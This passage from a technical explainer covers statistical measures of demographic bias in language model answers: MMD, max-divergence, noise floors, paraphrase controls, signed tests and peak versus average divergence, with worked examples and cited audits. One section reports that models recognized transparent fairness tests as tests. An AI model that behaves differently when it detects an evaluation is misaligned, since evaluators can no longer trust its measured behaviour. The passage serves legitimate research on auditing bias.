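Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, also uses the content of the answers, through a function k(x, y) called a kernel that measures how similar two answers are. *A Kernel Approach to Multivariate Generalized Gammas Convolutions* (2026) gives its square as

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are two answers from P, and Y and Y′ are two from Q. The first two terms are the average similarities within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between groups. FiSCo, the claim-by-claim method, rests on a similar comparison.

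The simplest kernel is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two answers to A match with probability 0.38, two answers to D with probability 0.42, and an answer to A matches an answer to D with probability 0.33. The squared MMD is therefore 0.38 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.33 = 0.14, and the MMD is 0.37. With this kernel, MMD equals the L2 norm.

The name comes from another definition of the measure, which *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) uses. Each answer gets a score, and the discrepancy is the largest gap between the two groups' average scores that any allowed set of scores can produce. The kernel determines which sets of scores are allowed. If it allows too few, the measure misses real differences. For example, a linear kernel on the job scale compares only the average position, so it gives zero when one group gets only office jobs and the other gets half trades and half professions. With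 a Gaussian kernel, whose similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical.

A Gaussian kernel needs a scale. If the scale is very small, any two different answers count as completely unlike, and if it is very large, all answers count as nearly the same. A common choice is the median distance between all pairs of answers in the sample, as *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) explains. MMD is symmetric and has a minimum of zero, and for kernels with values between 0 and 1 it cannot exceed √2. Its values have no natural unit, so they are hard to interpret without a comparison. Its advantage for language models is that it works directly on embeddings, without first sorting the answers into clusters.

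### Max-divergence

The last measure depends on a single answer, the one with the most unequal probabilities:

D∞(P, Q) = max |ln (p(x) / q(x))|.

For A and D the ratios are 2.5 for trades, 1.25 for office jobs and 3 for professions, so the max-divergence is ln 3, or about 1.10. The measure is symmetric because it divides the larger probability by the smaller one, and it ranges from zero to infinity.

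*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) builds a fairness standard called differential fairness on this measure. A system is ε-differentially fair if no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely for one group as for another. The standard is based on the 80% rule, a US guideline for employment discrimination. Under that rule, a favorable outcome rate for one group that is less than 80% of another's is evidence of adverse impact. The 80% threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.2231. Differential fairness extends the rule to every outcome and every pair of groups, including groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as race and gender.

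The standard guarantees that, for any non-negative benefits assigned to the outcomes, one group's average benefit is at most e^ε times another's. With an ε of ln 3, as for A and D, one group's average benefit can be at most three times another's.

The largest ratio between groups may come from an unfavorable outcome, such as being rejected for a job. In one example, an employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. Scores average 10 in one group and 12 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. About 31% of the first group and 93% of the second are hired, a ratio of about three. The rejection rates are 69% and 7%, a ratio of about ten. Because ε is the natural log of the largest ratio, the rejection rates determine its value, 2.337.

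Like Kullback-Leibler, max-divergence can become infinite when one group never gets an answer that the other does, but max-divergence does so whichever group has the zero. Foulds and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to every count, though the result can depend heavily on the constant. If a harmful answer appears in none of 1,000 answers for one group and 10 of 1,000 for another, adding 1 to each count gives a ratio of 11, while adding 0.5 gives 21.

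### A rare harmful answer

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 replies to one group and once in 100 replies to another. All its other answers are harmless and count as one value of the response feature. The table compares this case with A and D, using one-unit steps for Wasserstein-1 and the matching kernel for MMD.

| Measure | Range | Symmetric | A and D | Rare harmful answer |
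|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0 to ∞ | No | 0.37 bits in both directions | 0.010 or 0.020 bits |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 1 bit | Yes | 0.090 bits | 0.003 bits |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0 to largest distance | Yes | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| MMD | 0 to √2 | Yes | 0.37 | 0.013 |
| Max-divergence | 0 to ∞ | Yes | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 |

Members of the second group are ten times as likely to get the harmful answer, but the two groups get almost the same treatment by every measure except the last.

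Total variation would also be 0.009 if the model gave an ordinary answer 50% of the time to one group and 50.9% to the other. Jensen-Shannon divergence distinguishes the two cases, since it is about 50 times larger for the rare answer. But its value for the rare answer, 0.003 bits, is still so small that a reader who looks only at the overall level would probably dismiss it.

The small values are correct. If each group has a million conversations, the second group gets 9,000 more harmful answers, which is 0.9% of its conversations and matches the total variation. Max-divergence has the opposite weakness. It would also be ln 10 if the harmful answer occurred once in a million replies for one group and ten times in a million for the other, a difference of nine answers. For rare harms, it is best to report the two rates, because readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference from them.

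Wasserstein distance is another way to account for severity. If a tester places the harmful answer 100 units from the harmless ones rather than 1 unit, the distance rises from 0.009 to 0.9. This makes the judgment about severity explicit, but the quality of the result depends on how well 100 reflects the severity of the harm.

### Who is worse off

None of these measures shows which group is worse off. If A and D exchanged rows, so that D got most of the professions, the five symmetric measures would stay the same. Kullback-Leibler depends on the order of the groups, but its values don't show which group is worse off either. In the rare-answer case, it is 0.020 bits from the second group to the first and 0.010 bits the other way. Those values would be the same if the rare answer were a tip about a scholarship, which would make the second group better off.

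A signed measure has to accompany the divergence, and it requires someone to decide which outcome is favorable. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, at the credit company Discover, set this out in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020). They fix the favorable direction in advance and subtract the protected group's rate of favorable outcomes from the other group's:

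signed gap = P(favorable | unprotected group) − P(favorable | protected group).

A positive gap means that the unprotected group receives the favorable outcome more often. If D is the protected group and a profession is the favorable outcome, the gap is 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20. Someone who considers a manual trade the favorable outcome would calculate 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 from the same answers and conclude that the model favors D.

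When outcomes have more than two levels, each group may be ahead on part of the scale. Suppose the recommended office jobs pay $45,000, the trades $50,000 and the professions $90,000. The Wasserstein distance between A and D is then $8,500. A's larger share of jobs that pay more than $50,000 contributes $8,000, and D's larger share of jobs that pay more than $45,000 contributes $500. The difference between the two parts, $7,500, is the gap between the groups' average recommended pay. Miroshnikov and colleagues split the distance in this way, and *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) also expresses each part as a percentage. In this example, 94% of the distance favors A.

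Yeo and Chen's results show what a sign adds. They had two early models, GPT-2 and XLNet, complete prompts such as "The woman works as" and "The man works as". They scored each job by how closely its word was associated with women in a set of word embeddings, where zero is neutral. GPT-2's average was 0.096 for prompts about women and 0.009 for prompts about men, and XLNet's averages were 0.099 and −0.005. The models gave women jobs stereotyped as female, while the jobs they gave men were fairly neutral. An unsigned divergence would have shown the gap but not that nearly all of it came from the prompts about women.

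The size of the gap also depended on the scoring. When Yeo and Chen used embeddings from which gender stereotypes had been partly removed, GPT-2's gap shrank from 0.087 to 0.022, though its direction stayed the same.

Signed measures can't replace divergences, because positive and negative gaps cancel. A model that favors men on half the prompts and women on the other half can have an average signed gap of zero. Gaps can also cancel in Lum and colleagues' skew score, but not in their neutrality score, which is unsigned.

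### When the choice of measure changes the ranking

Total variation and max-divergence can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose one model recommends applying for a promotion to 60% of men and 50% of women, and another recommends it to 5% of men and 1% of women. The first has the larger total variation, 0.10 compared with 0.04. The second has the larger max-divergence, because its largest probability ratio between the groups is 5, compared with 1.25 for the first.

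Some measures also take the size of the group into account. Statistical parity subgroup fairness, which Foulds and colleagues compare with their own standard, is the largest value over all groups s of

|P(favorable) − P(favorable | s)| × P(s),

where P(s) is the group's share of the population. In one of their examples, a majority gets the favorable outcome 80% of the time and a minority 10% of the time. If the minority is half the population, this measure is 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, the measure falls to 0.007, although nothing has changed for its members. The max-divergence is ln 8 in both cases. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that there are reasons for the weighting: it makes estimates from a sample more reliable, and someone who cares about total welfare may accept it. But it can hide severe treatment of a small group.

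Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, applied both measures to six models. They used BBQ, a collection of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people, such as a Latino taxi driver and a white dentist. The table shows the results for 1,440 questions that combine race with social class and contain enough information to determine the answer. The stereotype score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when most of the answers that name a person match the stereotype.

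| Model | Accuracy | Size-weighted gap | Max-divergence | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.72 | 0.02 | 1.11 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o looks slightly worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on the size-weighted gap but clearly better on max-divergence. Gemma 3 has the second-lowest max-divergence and the highest stereotype score. The size-weighted gaps are so small and close together that they hardly distinguish the models. The max-divergences correspond to ratios between 1.4 and 3.

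The absolute values need some caution because these questions have correct answers, and a model that always answered correctly would reproduce any imbalance between groups in the answer key. Such an imbalance can't explain why the rankings differ, since all six models answered the same questions.

On questions about race and gender that left out the information needed to answer, max-divergence made Llama 3 look fairer than GPT-4o, even though Llama 3 guessed far more often. The correct response was "unknown", and GPT-4o gave it almost every time. Its few other answers were spread unevenly, so at least one group had a zero count and the max-divergence was infinite. Llama 3 answered "unknown" only 24% of the time, but its max-divergence was 0.53. Boufaied and colleagues warn that such measures are not very informative when nearly all the answers are "unknown".

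Changing the measure doesn't always change how models rank. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct had the least gender bias of their five models under both Jensen-Shannon divergence and the L2 norm, in every condition they tested. When one model is closer to the reference distribution on nearly every answer, most measures will favor it.

Measures of similarity between individual answers can disagree even more. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) ran 10,858 tests on GPT-4o mini and compared several ways to decide whether two answers were similar enough to pass. With latent semantic analysis, which compares texts through patterns in their vocabulary, about 75% of the tests failed. With another measure, CS-BERT, the highest failure rate was 6.32%. The study rates latent semantic analysis as the best performer because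 it found the most failures, but a measure can also find many failures because it is too sensitive to harmless differences in wording.

*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods on five models: accuracy on BBQ, ratings by a language model, and the largest Wasserstein-1 distance between groups' sentiment scores. For gender, Google's flan-t5-xl ranked first (least biased) on the model ratings and last on sentiment. Asked why men are obsessed with sports, it replied "They are competitive", which the rating model scored 7 out of 10 and counted as unbiased. A longer answer from a Llama model, which called the obsession complex and gave several causes, scored 5 and counted as biased. For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B ranked last on BBQ but second on the model ratings, perhaps because it often declined to answer when BBQ expected a definite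 reply. The three methods used different prompts and response features as well as different formulas, so the divergence measure alone can't explain these reversals.

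## Telling a group effect from ordinary variation in the answers

A divergence above zero can have causes other than the group cue. Sampling makes a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. Many models also change some of their answers after any rewording, whether or not it concerns a group. The result can also depend on how the prompt signals the group and how the tester asks the question. Controlling for one of these factors leaves the others in place, and several published disparities have disappeared under a stricter comparison.

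### Sampling alone produces a positive divergence

In the running example, the model treats groups A and B identically, so the true divergence between them is zero. But a tester who collects 20 answers per group will measure zero in only about 2% of runs, when the two sets of counts match exactly. Any mismatch pushes the estimate up. Since a divergence can't be negative, these errors don't cancel out when the tester averages over many prompts.

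The size of this bias is easiest to work out for Jensen-Shannon divergence. Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, write it in terms of entropy, H, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q),

where M is again the mixture of the two groups. A sample tends to look less spread out than the distribution it comes from, partly because it misses some of the rare answers. With k answer categories and n answers, the estimated entropy is too low by about (k − 1)/(2n) nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This error affects both groups. The mixture contains twice as many answers, so its entropy is too low by only half as much. The estimated divergence is therefore too high by about

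(k − 1)/(2n) − (k − 1)/(4n) = (k − 1)/(4n).

With 20 categories and 100 answers per group, the bias is 19/400, or 0.0475 nats. The true divergence between groups A and D is 0.062 nats, so a model that treated two groups identically would appear to have about three quarters of that disparity. With 1,000 answers per group, the bias falls to about 0.005 nats.

A more detailed response feature therefore needs more data. Sorting answers into 20 kinds of job instead of three makes the bias 9.5 times as large for the same number of answers. For word frequencies, Shade and Altmann show that the bias shrinks more slowly than 1/n because longer texts keep introducing new words.

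Total variation has the same problem. Suppose a model advises exactly half of each group to apply for a promotion. With 100 answers per group, the estimated total variation will average 0.056. Four times as many answers would only halve this average, but would cut the Jensen-Shannon bias to a quarter. Published divergences are hard to compare unless they come from similar numbers of answers and categories.

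A tester can also measure the effect of chance directly with a permutation test, as Ghosal and colleagues did for topics. If the real grouping gives a larger divergence than 95% of random regroupings of the same answers, chance is an unlikely explanation. FiSCo compares answers within and between groups for the same purpose.

### How often an unchanged prompt gets a different answer

Instead of estimating a divergence, many studies count flips, meaning counterfactual pairs whose two prompts get different answers. Flip counts also have a noise floor. If a model answers yes with probability p, two independent answers to the same prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches 50% when p is one half.

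Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this variation for a clinical agent, a model that works through a patient's case in several steps. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. Two runs of the same case disagreed about an action 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A flip rate of 10% could therefore be a clear group effect in one model and well within the ordinary variation of another.

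The floor also depends on the settings. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the first model's disagreement. At temperature zero, three of the four models that ran on local machines always repeated their answers, but the answers of a model hosted by a company still varied. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a tester has to measure the floor with the same settings as the audit.

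In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), Young and Matthews did this in an audit of pain treatment, where human clinicians have a record of undertreating minority patients. They gave models six cases of acute pain and varied the patient's race and sex, using either a label or a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a type of painkiller. Each request used a seed, a number that fixes the model's random draws, so that two patients could get answers based on the same draws. The table shows how often the decision to recommend a strong opioid changed when names signaled the group.

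| Model | Same patient, new seed (noise floor) | Different patient, same seed | Different patient, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16.0% | 8.6% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% | 2.9% | 9.2% |

The middle column makes the models look better than they are, because its pairs share a seed and the noise-floor pairs do not. In the last column, which gives the fair comparison, changing the patient flipped the decision slightly more often than the noise floor for two models and slightly less often for the other two.

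Young and Matthews then extended the audit to 17 models, some in several settings, and added 50 cases written by a clinician. With different seeds, changing the patient's identity raised the flip rate above the noise floor by a median of only 0.5 percentage points. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because, with so many tests, some will look significant by chance.

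### Comparing a group swap with a harmless rewording

Repeating a prompt doesn't show how a model reacts to a change in wording. A gender swap changes some of the words, and part of its effect may have nothing to do with gender. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same number of tokens. In one 58-token question, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase did too, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly". Without this matching, the comparison can overstate or understate the effect of gender. When the researchers asked a model whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%.

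The swap and the paraphrase start from the same prompt, which allows a paired test. For prompt i, let d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) be the divergence between the answers to the original and to the gender-swapped version, and let d(pᵢ, pᵢ″) be the same for the paraphrase. The difference is

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″).

A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average of Δᵢ is above zero. Answers to borderline prompts change after almost any edit. Pairing prevents these prompts from distorting the result, because they raise both divergences.

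On the medical exam questions, gender swaps flipped 14.9% of the smaller model's answers and paraphrases flipped 14.1%, with average divergences of 0.101 and 0.096. Neither difference was significant. The larger model's answers varied less, and the gender swap had a detectable effect, flipping 7.4% of answers compared with 6.0% for paraphrases. An effect of the same small size is easier to detect when paraphrasing alone changes fewer answers.

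Yang and colleagues also repeated an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had reported that models are sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. They took 100 patient descriptions and swapped the gender, removed it, or rewrote the text in an uncertain or a colorful style. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Comparing the answers on five measures gave 120 tests. After correction, neither gender change had a significant effect. Only five tests were significant, all for the colorful style on the smaller model.

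When the swaps were compared only with repeated answers to the same prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model were significant, including the gender swap for two of the larger model's three questions. Twelve of the 14 were no longer significant when the comparison was with paraphrases. Yang and colleagues caution that the two tests also use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop.

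A null result is informative only if the test could have found an effect. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and flip rates have little power. If the probability of a yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85, yes is still the most likely answer, so a flip rate based on the most likely answers stays at zero, while a divergence calculated from the probabilities detects the change. Yang and colleagues simulated this by adding effects of known size to real model outputs. Jensen-Shannon divergence detected moderate effects reliably, but the flip rate detected them only about 5% of the time, which is the expected rate of false alarms. The divergence's advantage was greatest where nearly all answers were the same, as with a MedPerturb question to which the smaller model answered yes in 99 of 100 cases. However, calculating the divergence requires the model's probabilities, which some companies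 don't provide.

The paraphrases may not preserve meaning, since a doctor might read "fairly intense" pain differently from "somewhat intense" pain. If they don't, they raise the noise floor and make real group effects harder to detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also used a second reference, an irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment, and gender had no significant effect relative to that either.

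Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, propose random word substitutions as the control. They gave 11 models invented cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending and sentencing, and changed names, for example from James Smith to Jamal Washington. For each case, they also made 20 random substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. A case counts as a win if the name swap changes the decision more often than the random edits do on average, and they treat a win rate above 55% as evidence of a systematic effect.

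As defined, this threshold is almost impossible to reach. A name swap can win a case only if it changes the decision, so the win rate can't be higher than the flip rate, and demographic swaps flipped only 2.2% of decisions on average. The paper reports no win rates. It bases its conclusions on a simpler control of 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. These small changes flipped about 5% of decisions, and demographic swaps flipped a smaller share in all ten fields. Changing the prestige of a source, for example from a bank's top analyst to a blog, flipped 22.6% of investment decisions.

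A single 5% baseline is too coarse for 11 different models. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 1.3% of its decisions across all the kinds of swap in the study, so its noise floor is probably far below 5%, and a demographic flip rate of 4% would be a warning sign. Invented cases may also understate demographic effects. When Basu and Chakraborty built 200 cases from real criminal records, changing the defendant's name or race flipped 7.5% of GPT-5.2's decisions, compared with 3.7% across all 11 models for invented criminal cases.

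### When the conclusion depends on the cue

Even after controlling for sampling and rewording, a tester can reach a conclusion that holds for only one kind of cue to the user's group. Tonneau and colleagues found that answers depended more on the type of cue (a name, label, earlier conversation or dialect) than on which group it signaled. For each of three models and three topics, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. In eight of the nine combinations, the answers favored Black users with one cue and white users with another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. A study using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

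These ratios are better evidence about bias than the study's correlation of 0.98 between the answers to Black and white users. A correlation measures whether the two sets of answers rise and fall together across prompts, so it ignores any constant gap between them. If a model always recommended exactly $1,000 less to Black users than to white users, the correlation would still be 1.

One reason for the disagreement is that some cues signal the group more clearly than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label. The rate was 9% to 36% from names (depending on the list), 10% from dialect, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. If a study based on names finds no disparity, the model may treat the groups alike, or it may have failed to infer the group from the names.

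Cues also change other features of a prompt. Translating a question into African American English lowered its reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic. OLMo 2 never inferred that the writer of a dialect prompt was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Someone who writes in this dialect gets a different answer whatever the cause, but a developer needs to know the cause to remove the difference.

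Using a single name for a group can also mislead. In the pain audit, Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of white men, by up to 0.12 points. Young and Matthews used two names for each group and could trace most of this difference to one white man's name. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than those for a patient called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than those for Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the audit, the model would have seemed to take white men's pain less seriously than everyone else's.

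### Ratings, rankings and planted disparities

Studies may also disagree because they ask the question in different forms. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models assess appeals for charitable aid. The models favored minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalized some groups when they ranked the appeals side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 applications or patient descriptions per field. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated these applications and descriptions from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in sets of four. The researchers chose the main test before collecting the data, and the study used 40,726 requests.

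They did not find the reversal. None of the 36 planned comparisons (four groups in three fields and three formats) was significant after correction. In hiring, applications with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half the 0.090 points Lukk had found for aid.

To check that their method could detect a disparity, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings. The method estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate could be distinguished from zero. The check shows that the method works for large disparities, but it offers little reassurance about the published ranking penalty, which was only 0.067 positions.

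Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too uncertain to show that order matters more than any group cue in the study, but it matters at least about as much. If the tester doesn't vary the order, the group that always comes first will appear to have an advantage.

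Vohra and Ravikiran also found an artifact in their own data. Under one rewording of the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but the schedule for this part of the study had accidentally matched Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the rewording changed the gap between the groups by only 0.01 points.

Their result doesn't rule out the reversal in every setting. They allowed the models to tie applicants, whereas earlier studies required a strict order, which may make a model separate applicants it would otherwise rank equally.

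### Models that recognize the test

Some sets in the ranking experiment contained the same application four times under four names, one for each race. The models gave all four the same rank every time. They may have been treating the applicants fairly, or they may have recognized the test and avoided showing a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore made sets in which the applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The models tied these too, so they weren't treating race as a special case.

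In a new session, the researchers showed each model its own earlier request and asked what it was for. Answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the race sets as tests of fairness or bias, and the same share of the hobby and neighborhood sets. Other sets disguised the test by mixing strong and weak applications, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality. The models described only 2% of these as bias tests.

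The wording of this question strongly affected the models' answers. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes that included a test of fairness, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised sets. But they also chose it for 74% of similar sets in which every name signaled the same race and gender, so the list probably suggested the answer.

The ties are weak evidence of how a model would choose between real applicants, whose applications are never identical. Lukk found that disparities in the aid study were several times larger in disguised tests than in transparent ones, where the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. This may be because the models recognized the transparent tests or because the text in those tests was identical, and the two always occur together in such tests. Studies that show a model one prompt at a time are less affected by this problem. When the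 models saw an application alone, they never described it as a bias test.

### A small bias under a wide noise floor

One objection to using a noise floor is that it could hide a small bias that always runs in the same direction, for example when a model changes 15% of its answers after any edit. A developer could then present an unstable model as a fair one.

For flip rates, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the objection is correct. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of a yes for two groups, and let δ be the difference between them. The expected flip rate is

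½ [2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + δ².

The flip rate between two groups is the average of their noise floors plus the square of the bias, which is the difference between their recommendation rates. Suppose a model recommends a strong painkiller to 50% of one group and 40% of another. The flip rate is 50% and the average noise floor is 49%, although one patient in ten loses the recommendation.

The flip rate can even fall below the noise floor if the tester measures that floor for only one group. For example, with probabilities of 60% and 80%, the flip rate is 44%, while two answers to the first group differ 48% of the time.

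The solution is to count how many flips favor each group. In the painkiller example, 1,000 pairs will produce about 500 flips, with 300 favoring the first group and 200 the second. Without a bias, the flips would split about evenly, and a split of 300 to 200 would almost never occur by chance. McNemar's test makes this comparison and needs only one answer per group for each case. Like other signed measures, it can miss biases that cancel out across cases.

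Regression does the same for probabilities. Yang and colleagues showed two Qwen models thousands of biographies of professors and nurses, asked for each person's profession, and repeated this with the gender swapped. For the larger model, the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. They then estimated

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the change in the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the odds). The value of dᵢ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. Random reactions to the wording end up in the error term εᵢ, while β captures the shift that consistently follows gender. It was about −0.5 for both models and highly significant, so making a biography female reduced the odds of "professor" by about 40%. Few final answers changed because the models were rarely close to undecided.

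Another of their reanalyses shows why direction matters. It used DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.0 on average. None of the 14 demographic comparisons exceeded the paraphrase baseline, but this test used unsigned measures, which ignore direction. So the label moved the answers about as far as a paraphrase did, but the test couldn't show whether paraphrases also moved them in one direction. They sometimes do, as when Yang and colleagues added "This patient record has been reviewed" to pain cases for the early model GPT-2 and its probability of refusing treatment shifted significantly for all eight groups. A signed group effect should therefore be compared with the signed effects of harmless edits.

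Averaging over many wordings is another way to separate a consistent bias from noise. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, inserted the names of countries, companies and politicians into about 1,000 sentences per task and used four versions of the instructions. They scored each name relative to the average for the same sentence. Effects specific to one sentence tend to cancel out over so many sentences, while a consistent bias remains. The models' answers were more favorable to Western and wealthier countries than to those of the Global South.

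Signed tests can find a small bias, but a null result doesn't prove there is no bias. An equivalence test limits how large an undetected bias could be. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be negligible, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. A noisy study fails the test because its interval is too wide, so it can't be used as evidence of fairness.

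Vohra and Ravikiran used the published disparities as their margins. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions, which is below the 0.067 that Lukk found for Asian applicants. The smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they could not rule out a penalty of the published size in either.

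In the pain audit, the bounds on group differences are tight for pain ratings but loose for opioid decisions. On the 50 clinician-written cases, every difference in pain ratings was within half a point of zero, and 237 of 238 were within a quarter of a point. For opioid decisions, results from the six original cases were too imprecise to rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The larger set gave tighter bounds, but 9 of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid could still have exceeded 10 percentage points.

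The audit also found a small, fairly consistent shift across models. When the prompt stated the patient's race, 15 of 17 model configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than white patients' pain, by a median of 0.03 points. Six differences were significant within a single configuration, and all six favored Black patients. The shift was weaker when only a name signaled race. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have taught models to be careful when a prompt states someone's race, though they did not test this. They consider a shift of this size clinically negligible.

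## Peak divergence and average divergence

An audit of twenty groups produces 190 pairwise divergences for each prompt, so most studies reduce the results to one or two numbers. If a study makes N comparisons, and d_c is the divergence in comparison c, then

average divergence = (1/N) Σ d_c and peak divergence = max d_c.

In the running example, the total variation is 0 between groups A and B, 0.05 between C and either A or B, 0.25 between C and D, and 0.30 between D and either A or B. Across the six pairs, the average is 0.158 and the peak is 0.30.

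Suppose there are seven groups, and the model treats six of them like A and the seventh like D. Only six of the 21 pairs include D, so the average falls to 0.086, while the peak stays at 0.30. Members of D still get a profession recommended a third as often as members of A. With 59 groups like A and one like D, the average would be 0.01.

The average describes a typical comparison, so it can hide one badly treated group. The peak reveals that group but not how common such treatment is, because it would also be 0.30 if the model treated half of all groups like A and the other half like D.

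### Published names for the peak

"Peak divergence" is not a standard term, and the same idea appears under many names. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) lists nine ways language processing researchers have combined results across groups, and several of these are peak measures. The table applies some published versions to the running example. Every row except the last uses only the share of answers that recommend a profession, which is 0.30 for A and B, 0.25 for C and 0.10 for D.

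| Published name | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min difference, max difference, range | Highest rate minus lowest rate | 0.20 |
| Max gap, max absolute difference | Largest distance between one group's rate and the average rate | 0.14 |
| Worst-minus-mean gap | Highest group loss minus average loss, if any other recommendation counts as a loss | 0.14 |
| Min-max ratio | Lowest rate divided by highest rate | 0.33 |
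| Worst-case KL divergence | Largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between any two groups | 0.37 bits |

Unlike the other metrics, the min-max ratio decreases as disparity grows, from 1 at equality to 0 at the largest possible disparity. A label such as "overall" also doesn't show whether a metric is an average or a maximum. Boufaied and colleagues use the size-weighted gap to measure overall disparities and max-divergence to measure the worst case, but both are maxima over groups.

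Studies of recommendations often use the sensitive-to-neutral similarity range (SNSR), which *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (2023) introduced together with a second measure, SNSV. The tester first asks for recommendations without a group cue, then adds cues and measures how similar each group's list is to the neutral one. SNSR is the highest of these similarities minus the lowest. SNSV is their standard deviation across all groups, although the V stands for variance. In an example from Doan and colleagues, the same lists give an SNSR of 0.0177 and an SNSV of 0.0067, so a reader who confused the two measures could think the values came from very different models.

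SNSR can be zero even when the groups get different recommendations. Suppose the neutral list has ten films, the men's list keeps five of them, and the women's list keeps the other five. Both lists are equally similar to the neutral one, so SNSR is zero, although the men's and women's lists may have no film in common. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) uses SNSR but treats it as a sign of sensitivity to demographic cues, not as direct evidence of discrimination.

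Some studies average the divergence over pairs of groups, and others average each group's distance from a common center. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses the second method, finding the distribution with the smallest average Jensen-Shannon divergence from all the others and reporting that average. With two possible answers, a model that completely reverses its position scores only about 0.46, and with three the maximum is about 0.56. A reader who expected a maximum of 1 would underestimate the inconsistency.

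### Group pairs, prompts and response features

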